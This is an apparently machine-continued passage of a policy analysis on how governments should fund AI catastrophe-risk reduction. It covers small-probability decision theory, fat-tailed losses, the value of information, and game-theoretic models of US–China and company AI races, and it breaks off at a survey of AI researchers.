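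The devil's paradox has less force for a government that counts only people now alive. If the first ticket saves one life and each swap multiplies the number by ten, the tenth swap promises 10 billion lives, more than there are people, and the chance of success is still 99%. The amount a mugger could extract is also limited. If the American loss from extinction is put at $3,300 trillion, a $1 billion programme must lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.3 million to pay for itself, whatever anyone claims about the distant future. These limits are a practical advantage of Shulman and Thornley's argument from present lives, although they don't settle the philosophical question.

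### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a simpler solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*: treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The main objection is that the result depends on how finely people describe the danger. Suppose an agency ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000, and AI could cause a catastrophe in 200 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The total risk would be 1%, but an agency that assessed each way separately would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this problem and also notes that someone who ignores all risks below the cut-off will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and so would see no value in research that lowered a risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million.

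Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all the outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end, up to a fixed total probability. Splitting a danger into 200 parts then makes no difference. But tail discounting only removes dangers that are small to begin with. If the risk of extinction is 1%, cutting it by one part in a trillion still counts in full, and safety researchers offer just such small cuts in sizeable risks.

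Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring some small probabilities, which is that the evidence is usually too imprecise to determine them. Nobody can tell whether a project's chance of success is one in 10¹⁵ or one in 10²⁰. This seems a better reason than smallness alone because it would let an agency ignore Pascal's mugger without also ignoring asteroid impacts, whose tiny probability can be estimated from the geological record.

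### Where the problem begins

Risks of 1% or even 0.1% are far too large to raise these puzzles. Shulman and Thornley note that 0.1% is about the average American's chance of dying in a car accident in the next ten years, and nobody thinks governments are fanatical for paying for crash barriers. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but denies that people should therefore make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. It adds that at 10⁻²⁰, it is tempting to disregard the event altogether. So the dispute starts at probabilities of about one in a million, a thousand times smaller than 0.1%.

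People often treat 1% as zero. In experiments that Wilkinson cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and mock jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These look like mistakes, so common intuition is a poor guide to where to set any cut-off below which probabilities are ignored.

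The size of the *reduction* in risk matters as well. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative values, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A government should judge the programme by its total effect, because it is choosing whether to fund the whole programme. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, a single $1 million grant lowers the chance by only 1 in 650 million. Funding that grant looks fanatical when it is considered alone, but a single metre of crash barrier also has a minute chance of saving anyone.

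The analogy with crash barriers is imperfect because their small chances of saving a life add up, over many miles and years, to a visible fall in deaths. Extinction happens at most once, so a government that pays for AI safety may never learn whether the money mattered. Monton similarly argues that maximising expected value is a poor policy for someone who lives only once and can't wait for gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on many people's separate choices, and that across all of them unlikely bets sometimes succeed. Similar reasoning applies to a government with dozens of unrelated programmes.

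Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a position between fanaticism and its opposite. He thinks reasonable people may treat extreme risks differently, but that in real conditions a minimal principle of rationality will very often require them to rank options by expected value, including some options whose probabilities seem small. If he is right, an official doesn't need to settle the dispute about fanaticism before funding research into a risk of 1% or 0.1%.

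### Fat tails and infinite losses

When a probability is unknown, the natural response is to average over the plausible values. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a serious problem with doing this for catastrophes, which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). His result, the dismal theorem, works roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has enough data to know how widely the possible outcomes are spread.
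2. So an analyst has to average over narrow spreads and wide ones. The wide ones supply nearly all of the extreme outcomes, and the average therefore has a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse.
3. Meanwhile each further loss of consumption hurts more than the last.
4. If the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite.

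In an invented example, a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying half of everyone's consumption, and smaller chances of leaving only a quarter, an eighth and so on. As in Jones's model, θ is 2, so each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the total loss of utility. The probability halves at each step in the fat-tailed case and falls to a quarter of its previous value in the thin-tailed case.

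| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Fat tail: probability | Adds to expected loss | Thin tail: probability | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 1 in 4,000 | 0.08% |
| 1/8 | 7 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.18% | 1 in 16,000 | 0.04% |
| 1/16 | 15 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.19% | 1 in 64,000 | 0.02% |
| All worse outcomes | | | no limit | | 0.02% |

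With a thin tail, the expected loss is equivalent to about 0.27% of consumption, and people would pay roughly that much to remove the danger. With a fat tail, each further row adds nearly 0.2%, so the total grows without limit as rows are added. People would then give up almost everything they have to remove a danger that begins with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

The economist William Nordhaus, known for his models of the costs of climate change, accepted the logic but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). The example supports his view. If θ is 1.5 instead of 2, the same fat tail gives an expected loss of only 0.6%. The loss is also finite if consumption cannot fall below some minimum. If that minimum is a thousandth of the present level, the expected loss is 1.8%.

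In Jones's model and in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, extinction is the worst possible outcome, because nothing worse than death can happen to anyone. Each life also has a finite value, so the expected loss is finite.

Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities, and those ideas survive the criticism quite well. Lowering the floor in the example from a thousandth of present consumption to a millionth raises the expected loss from 1.8% to 3.8%, although nobody has any evidence about life at either level. Growiec and Prettner's figures also depended on the minimum that people need to survive. Economists have argued for years about how heavily climate policy should discount the future, but the abstract of the published version of Weitzman's paper (2009) concludes that fat-tailed uncertainty can readily outweigh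 the effects of discounting.

An infinite expected loss would not help a government set a budget. Any project that slightly reduced such a danger would be infinitely valuable, so the government could not choose between asteroid defence and AI safety. Weitzman's work better supports research on how bad the worst cases could be, since evidence that rules out the most extreme outcomes can change the estimate of expected loss more than precise data on ordinary cases.

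### Correcting noisy estimates

Rough estimates mislead even when no payoff is infinite. An agency that ranks hundreds of proposals by their estimated benefits will tend to pick those whose sponsors overestimated the benefits most.

Say that a project has an estimated benefit-cost ratio of 1,000, but that such estimates are typically wrong by two powers of ten, so the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100,000. Before seeing the estimate, the agency expected a ratio of about 1, give or take one power of ten, because that is how similar projects have turned out. It should now combine the estimate with that expectation, or prior, and give more weight to whichever is more precise. An estimate of 1,000 is 10³, so in powers of ten the calculation is

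3 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.6

The corrected ratio is 10⁰·⁶, or about 4. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the amount depends on the size of the error:

| Typical error of the estimate | Corrected median ratio |
|---|---|
| Half a power of ten | 250 |
| One power of ten | 32 |
| Two powers of ten | 4 |
| Three powers of ten | 2 |

A median of 4 is still quite good, but the project has about a one in four chance of not covering its cost. Another project with an estimated ratio of 10 and an error of half a power of ten has a corrected median of about 6, so the agency might well prefer it to the one with an estimated ratio of 1,000.

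Shrinkage also gives a fairly good answer to Pascal's mugger. If the mugger promises a return of 10¹⁵ to 1 and such promises are typically wrong by 15 powers of ten, the corrected median is 1.2, close to what Pascal believed before they met.

Ranking the projects by expected value, which is the mean rather than the median, reverses their order. The project with a median of 4 has a mean ratio of about 33, because a small chance of an enormous success pulls up the average, while the other project has a mean of about 11. The mean depends heavily on the assumed shape of the prior far from the middle. It is sensible to calculate both figures, because if a project looks good only on the mean, the case for it rests on a tail that nobody has observed.

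### Precaution when probabilities are unknown

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited form of precaution, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, governments should take special measures against potential catastrophes even when officials cannot estimate their probabilities, but should also consider the cost of the measures and any new dangers they create.

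Sunstein has warned just as firmly against probability neglect, the habit of reacting to how frightening an outcome is without considering how likely it is. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. American counterterrorism policy made the same mistake under the "one percent doctrine," which treated a 1% chance as a certainty. Whether people ignore a 1% risk or treat it as nearly certain thus seems to depend on how much it scares them.

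Some formal decision rules don't need probabilities. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, they work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice they might have made, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Both rules can be tried on an imaginary ten-year programme that costs $100 billion and, if it works, removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction. This is a hundred times the cost assumed for the same reduction in an earlier example. If the risk is 1%, as in that example, or 0.01%, a successful programme would prevent an expected American loss of $330 billion or $3.3 billion respectively. The table shows the spending plus whatever part of that loss remains, in billions of dollars.

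| | Risk is 1%, research works | Risk is 0.01%, research works | Risk is 1%, research fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 330 | 3 | 330 |
| Programme | 100 | 100 | 430 |

If the government is sure that the research will work, only the first two columns matter. The worst result is then a loss of $330 billion without the programme and $100 billion with it, so a government that follows maximin will pay for the programme at any price up to $330 billion. If it allows for failure, the programme's worst result is a loss of $430 billion, and it pays nothing. Under minimax regret, the government pays whether or not it allows for failure. Without the programme, the largest regret is $230 billion, since the government could have spent $100 billion to avoid a loss of $330 billion. With the programme, the largest regret is the $100 billion wasted if the research fails. The government therefore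 pays at any price up to about $165 billion.

Precaution is harder to apply to rivalry, because people who want opposite policies can appeal to the same rule of guarding against the worst case even when its probability is unknown. Some people regard advanced AI as the potential catastrophe and want to hold back capability research, while others regard domination by a rival as the catastrophe and want to speed it up. Sunstein argues more generally that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including inaction, because every option carries risks.

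Maximin gives an answer without considering which disaster is more likely, but a slight change in how people rate the disasters can reverse the policy it favours. In an invented example, racing leads to a harm of 100 if AI is the real danger and 10 if the rival is. Holding back leads to a harm of 20 if AI is the danger and 90 if the rival is. Maximin favours holding back because its worst result is 90, compared with 100 for racing. If the harm from domination by the rival is rated at 110 instead of 90, maximin favours racing. Minimax regret, which also ignores probabilities, gives a tie with the first set of figures and favours racing with the second.

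Precaution supports safety research more clearly than it supports racing or holding back. If the rival turns out to be the greater danger, a government that paid for safety research has wasted some money but has not given up its lead. This holds only if the spending is too small to crowd out other defences and the results do little to help the rival build more powerful systems.

### Studying the danger before paying for the cure

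Governments can often buy information before they commit to a programme. Suppose the same $100 billion programme costs $10 billion a year for ten years, after which the danger arrives. Assume also that the research works and that each year of work contributes equally. The whole programme has a net benefit of $230 billion if the risk is 1%, but loses about $97 billion if the risk is 0.01%. A $1 billion study would show which risk is correct.

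The table compares the expected net benefit of four plans, in billions of dollars, at different levels of confidence among officials that the risk is 1%.

| Chance that the risk is 1% | Whole programme, no study | Two-year study first | Five-year study first | Start now, stop after two years if the study finds a low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −31 | 36 | 22 | 30 |
| 50% | 67 | 91 | 57 | 104 |
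| 80% | 165 | 146 | 91 | 179 |

At 20%, the programme would lose money on current evidence, so the government should fund the study and wait. With the study, a project that officials ought to reject becomes worth $36 billion, because they will spend $80 billion on the remaining eight years of work only if the danger is real.

If the danger has a 50% chance of being real and the only alternative is to commit to all ten years, a study is worth waiting for if it takes less than about four years. At 80%, the limit is about one year, because the danger is probably real and each year of waiting loses a tenth of the protection.

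Whether the chance of the higher risk is 50% or 80%, the best plan is to start work immediately and stop if the study finds little danger. In this example, a year of research costs $10 billion and prevents $33 billion of expected loss if the higher risk, 1%, is the true one, so it pays for itself whenever the chance of that is above about 30%. Below that, the government should wait for the study. Real programmes also have start-up and shutdown costs, which are a reason to wait a little longer, but if researchers take years to train, that is a reason to start sooner.

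A study is valuable only if it might change the decision. If officials initially think there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1%, a reassuring result from a study that is wrong 20% of the time lowers that chance only to 50%. They should still continue the programme, so the study is a waste of money. If they start at 50%, the same result lowers the chance to 20%, and they should stop the programme.

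For AI, it is hard to find a study that can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk even four times out of five. Astronomers can use telescopes to determine whether a particular large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable instrument for extinction caused by AI. Researchers can more easily test the other uncertain input, how effective the spending would be, for example by planting hidden faults in AI systems and checking whether a proposed safety method finds them. A few billion dollars spent on such tests could show whether a much larger programme would achieve anything, even if the risk itself remained unknown. Funding the programme in stages is worth more than committing to all ten years at the outset only if the government is willing to stop because of what the study finds.

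## Game-theoretic models of rivalry and safety

The economic models above have a single decision-maker, who pays for the research and gets the benefit. When two countries face the same danger, the best budget for each depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to restraint, though it can't predict what the United States or China will spend.

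### Two countries and one shared risk

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost each of two countries $1,000 billion. Either country can pay for safety research, and the results protect both. If they spend S billion dollars between them, then

risk = 2% × exp(−0.2 × S)

With no research, the risk is 2% and each country expects to lose $20 billion. Each extra $1 billion spent on research cuts the remaining risk by about 18%.

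A country acting alone considers only its own loss. An extra $1 billion of research saves it 0.2 × 20 × exp(−0.2 × S) billion dollars, so it stops paying when

4 × exp(−0.2 × S) = 1, which gives S = 5 × ln 4 = 6.9

The two countries together therefore spend $6.9 billion, and the risk falls to 0.5%. If they decide jointly, they count both losses, and an extra $1 billion saves twice as much:

8 × exp(−0.2 × S) = 1, which gives S = 5 × ln 8 = 10.4

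They now spend $10.4 billion in total, and the risk falls to 0.25%. If they split the spending equally, each country's spending plus expected loss is $7.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion when they act separately.

When the two countries set their budgets separately, they spend a total of $6.9 billion, the same amount one would spend if the other spent nothing. So if one government raises its safety budget by $1 billion, the other can cut its own by $1 billion, and the risk stays at 0.5%. A unilateral increase lowers the risk only when the other country has nothing left to cut. The country with more to lose may end up paying for everything. If one country's loss were $1,500 billion, it would want a total of $9 billion, and the other would contribute nothing.

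A matching agreement would solve this. If each country promises to match every dollar the other spends, each dollar a country spends buys two dollars of research, and both have a reason to keep spending up to $10.4 billion.

Real research budgets are less interchangeable than those in the example, so the offset is probably smaller. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that depend on a common AI provider. When the provider invests more in safety, the companies invest less, but total safety investment does not fall.

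### A prize for being first

Now suppose the country that builds the technology first also wins $100 billion, and each country's chance of being first equals its share of total capability spending. Each country has $10 billion to divide between capability and safety research.

If both countries put $3.5 billion into safety, as they would without the prize, another $1 billion of safety research is worth $1 billion to the country that pays for it. The same money spent on capability raises that country's expected winnings by about $3.8 billion. Both therefore move money to capability until an extra dollar is worth the same in either use, which happens when each spends $9.1 billion on capability and $0.9 billion on safety. The risk is then 1.4%, nearly three times what it would be without the prize.

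Each country still has a 50% chance of winning, so the $18 billion they spend on capability has improved neither country's odds. The example also assumes, in racing's favor, that capability research creates no danger of its own.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) with the first formal model of how AI developers might skimp on safety to win a race. The players are teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, but more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

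The result depends on the size of the lead and on enmity, the share of a good outcome's value that a team loses if its rival wins. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can afford a safety level of

safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − lead, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × s. It will let the leader win only if (1 − enmity) × s is at least s − lead, which means s can be no higher than lead / enmity.

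With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to 40%. Reducing enmity can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can be in more danger if they know how capable their rivals are, because teams that learn they are almost level have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies this problem in competition between states. Its draft version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compares races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or public. One of its main results is that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that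 a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

In the formula above, learning about a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 1, the risk is 90% if teams discover a lead of 0.1, but 10% if they discover a lead of 0.9. Whether it is safer for governments to know each other's progress therefore depends partly on how close they are in the race.

### A catastrophe that hits both sides

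Recent models differ on whether countries would stop racing if the possible catastrophe were bad enough, and a small game shows why. Two countries compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses whether to race or pause. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one country's expected result.

| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Its choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
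|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Pause | 0 | −60 |
| 300 | Race | 20 | −20 |
| 1,000 | Pause | 0 | −200 |
| 1,000 | Race | −120 | −160 |

If the catastrophe means a loss of 300, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 1,000, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither side gains by breaking it.

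Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar conclusion, according to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). In their model of two equally placed players, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, they warn that incentives will still favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers.

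Tan considers two players, either states or companies, that are already racing. The loser gets almost nothing, and each player expects its rival to deploy AI anyway. This corresponds to the last column of the table, where racing is better than pausing by 40 in both games. The damage from the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison because the country suffers it either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which players deploy AI despite an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the table's game, mutual racing has a negative expected value for any prize below 150 if the damage is 300, and for any prize below 500 if it is 1,000.

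He expects that even serious accidents would not deter the players, because the prize would remain. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. In the table's game, if the winner had to give half the prize to the loser, the advantage of 40 from racing would disappear.

Tan's result holds exactly only if one side's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. If a country can lower the risk by pausing even while its rival continues, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one favours restraint. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, pausing is the better choice when it lowers the risk from 20% to below 16%. With a loss of 10,000, lowering it to just under 19.6% is enough. Safety research also lowers the risk whether or not anyone stops racing, so Tan's argument does not weaken the case for it.

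Roussel and colleagues model two states and allow one to be ahead. They assume that a state which races to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work) runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that a pause brings maximum safety. The assumption that drives their result is that losing control of AI can be much worse than losing to a rival. Four situations are possible:

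- Both states pause because the catastrophe would be too costly.
- Both race because each fears the other more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it doesn't trust the other.
- The leader pauses, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A moratorium is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is small, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. But the harm from losing control also has to be very large. If a state is certain to win the race but has a 15% chance of losing control, never building superintelligence is better for it only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 / 0.15), which extinction could easily be.

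Roussel and colleagues believe that states are moving towards a moratorium because people increasingly see the danger. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters think but not how governments weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of defeat. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### Competing companies

A government that funds capability research also affects how domestic companies compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

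Companies all race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Tan applies the same reasoning to states.

A subsidy that gives every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can spend on safety as well as speed. A government that wants to support AI companies should therefore know how many will compete. The model also provides an argument for a public AI project that puts safety first, since private competitors may respond by becoming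 more cautious.

Other models of companies show that competition can encourage caution. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, especially when companies use similar technology. But companies may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without running their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, companies that compete on safety invest more in it, although competition also lowers the profits that fund this investment. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether customers reward the safest product or the first one.

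### Rivals who can watch each other

In the race models of Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al., players make a single choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge.

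A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on h, the rate at which racing exposes them to disaster:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If h is between that figure and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

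When both companies race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − g. Their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), because the rival's progress cancels some of the gain. If the hazard is smaller than that, the companies would rather race. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g) × α, so only a greater hazard would make it slow down alone.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and h = 0.9. If the leader slows down and the rival responds by pacing once it has caught up, both are better off. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down for a while and 0.3448 from racing. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, so the outcome depends mainly on what each company expects the other to do.

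The model provides an argument for safety research that is missing from models with one decision-maker. Faster safety research lets companies advance faster without danger, so they gain less by racing. With g at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.15, pacing cannot last. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes possible but not certain, because racing is still stable too.

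Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a company's internal models stay hidden until release, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of risk, pacing works only if the delay before release is short enough. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals can instead increase danger, but in their model nobody can respond to what they learn by slowing down later. Money spent on monitoring AI development is more likely to help if governments can use the results to reward restraint.

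### How much of the hurry comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effects of competition. In its model, three AI companies compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. An accident at any of them would destroy the value of all three.

Gan models AI companies during the period between AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule sets the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint value, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%.

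A racing company has two extra reasons to hurry. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and hurrying can improve its odds of winning the prize. Gan measures these incentives by the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a company to delay one more month. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough. A racing company requires 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for ordinary impatience, 0.5% for the danger it ignores and 7.5% for the prize.

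The share of the risk that comes from the contest for the prize is harder to determine. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so neither figure measures how much competition contributes in reality.

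The inputs also limit what the model can show. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether the prize is that important.

The model is more useful for showing how companies might respond to better safety research. If every month of safety work produced 25% more knowledge and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But greater safety makes speed more attractive, so they would raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%. That would cancel about a quarter of the benefit, leaving the risk at 66%.

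Even so, the improvement reduces risk by nine percentage points in a race and by only one under the common rule, where risk is already low. A race makes each safety advance less effective than planned, but it also leaves far more risk to remove. On these figures, governments that cannot stop a race have more reason to fund safety research.

Research is still a poor substitute for agreement. If all three companies raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race is still 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule. If only one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would achieve.

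### When a lead makes the world safer

The combined argument in the first section depends on the premise that leading lowers the total risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula partly supports this, since a leader with a larger advantage can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. But a subsidy may change more than the size of the lead. The table starts from a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5.

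| What the subsidy does | Lead | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The lead grows and the rival does not react | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The rival spends as much and keeps up | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The lead grows, but so does hostility | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% |
| The rival steals the results and gains ground | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |

The subsidy lowers the risk only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. A secret crash programme that looks like a bid for domination could easily fail to meet this condition.

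The lead also has to be long enough for the safety work. Suppose a country needs six extra months to make a dangerous system safe before deploying it, and a subsidy would add three months to its lead. The subsidy gives the country enough time if it is already four months ahead, but not if the rivals are level, and it is unnecessary if the country is already a year ahead. Capability spending therefore improves safety only over a limited range of leads, and a government would need to know its position quite well to tell whether it was in that range.

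Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If so, protecting a lead with better security at AI laboratories may cost less than extending it with faster research. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could start a war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate its strength or fear that it will soon fall behind. The first section's formula for total risk omits this risk of war. In that section's example, a crash programme with no side effects lowered the risk from 6% to 5.2%. A 0.8-point increase in the risk of an equally terrible war would cancel the gain.

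A long lead also does no good if the leader does not slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capability is far ahead of safety knowledge will race forever, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. A capability subsidy without matching safety research could push a leader into that position.

The models differ on how the leader's restraint affects the rival. Roussel and colleagues describe four situations, and in one of them the laggard exploits the leader's pause. In Gan's model, when nearly equal companies compete and one slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is large enough relative to what each company is worth without it. The prize must be more than three times that worth with three companies, and more than eight times with four. With only two, the rival always slows a little. If the same held for two great powers, a modest and visible slowdown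 would be less risky than people who favour racing suppose. But the model does not include military competition, which could make a laggard behave very differently.

The case for subsidising a leader is strongest when a moderate increase in funding would give it enough time for specific safety work, it has committed to doing that work, and its rival cannot easily match or steal the results. If those conditions don't hold, spending the same money on safety research or protection against theft would improve safety more.

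### What safety work costs in a race

Some opponents of AI safety measures argue that such measures would make the United States lose its lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that the cost is too small to matter. He estimates that the tests in recent safety bills would cost a company perhaps $25 million per model, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a leading model might soon cost. People at AI companies told him that 1% was more realistic after accounting for delay and complexity, and he allows another 1% for future demands such as outside audits.

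At the time, Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. A 2% increase in costs would reduce that ratio to about 9.8 to one. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, America would lose three to six days of it. By comparison, the estimates he cites suggest that selling advanced chips to China could reduce America's advantage in newly installed computing power to about two to one.

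He also considers the possibility that he is badly wrong and that ten measures each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and cut the advantage to five to one, or by about four to seven months, which could decide a close race. He accepts that safety rules might one day be strict enough to matter, particularly if China overcomes its shortage of chips. But some safety measures could lengthen the lead, because protecting AI systems from theft and tracking the location of chips would make it harder for China to obtain American technology.

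The main weakness of Alexander's estimate is that it covers only disclosure and testing, which cost little unless the tests reveal a serious danger. The developer may then have to wait until researchers can fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face a similar trade-off if they believe others are not taking comparable precautions.

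Gan's formula for the pace of research gives a rough estimate of how much a much larger safety effort would delay a company. If the company moved a fifth of its computing power from capability research to safety, its 18-month development period would lengthen by about three months. The delay is so short because computing power keeps growing and because, in the model, halving the computing power for research slows progress by less than half. If the company took the computing power from customer services instead, it would lose revenue, but development would take no longer. Safety research at universities or state laboratories would delay companies only where it competed with them for chips and researchers.

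A country that is one or two years ahead could lose three months and keep its lead, but a company whose closest competitor is only weeks behind could be overtaken. That competitor may be in the same country, so the pressure to neglect safety may come from domestic competition as much as from China. A government could relieve that pressure by imposing the same safety requirements on all its companies, which would leave their relative positions unchanged and use up only part of the national lead.

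## How likely is an AI catastrophe? Surveys, forecasts and incidents

The models so far assume a risk of AI catastrophe rather than estimating it, and their figures differ widely. Jones uses 1%, Roussel and colleagues assume 15% for a state that races to superintelligence, and Gan borrows a figure of 75% for companies in a race. The available evidence on which figure is closest to the truth comes from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and the behaviour of existing AI systems.

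The estimates are hard to compare because people are forecasting different things. Some count only human extinction, while others include any event that kills a tenth of humanity, and many set no time limit. Jones's model needs the risk over about ten years. If someone gives a probability p for the next T years, and the risk is the same every year, then

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(10/T)

A 5% risk over a century is therefore only about 0.5% per decade.

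### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded, about 15% of those invited. Most of them answered one of three questions about extinction:

| What is the probability of... | Median answer |
|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
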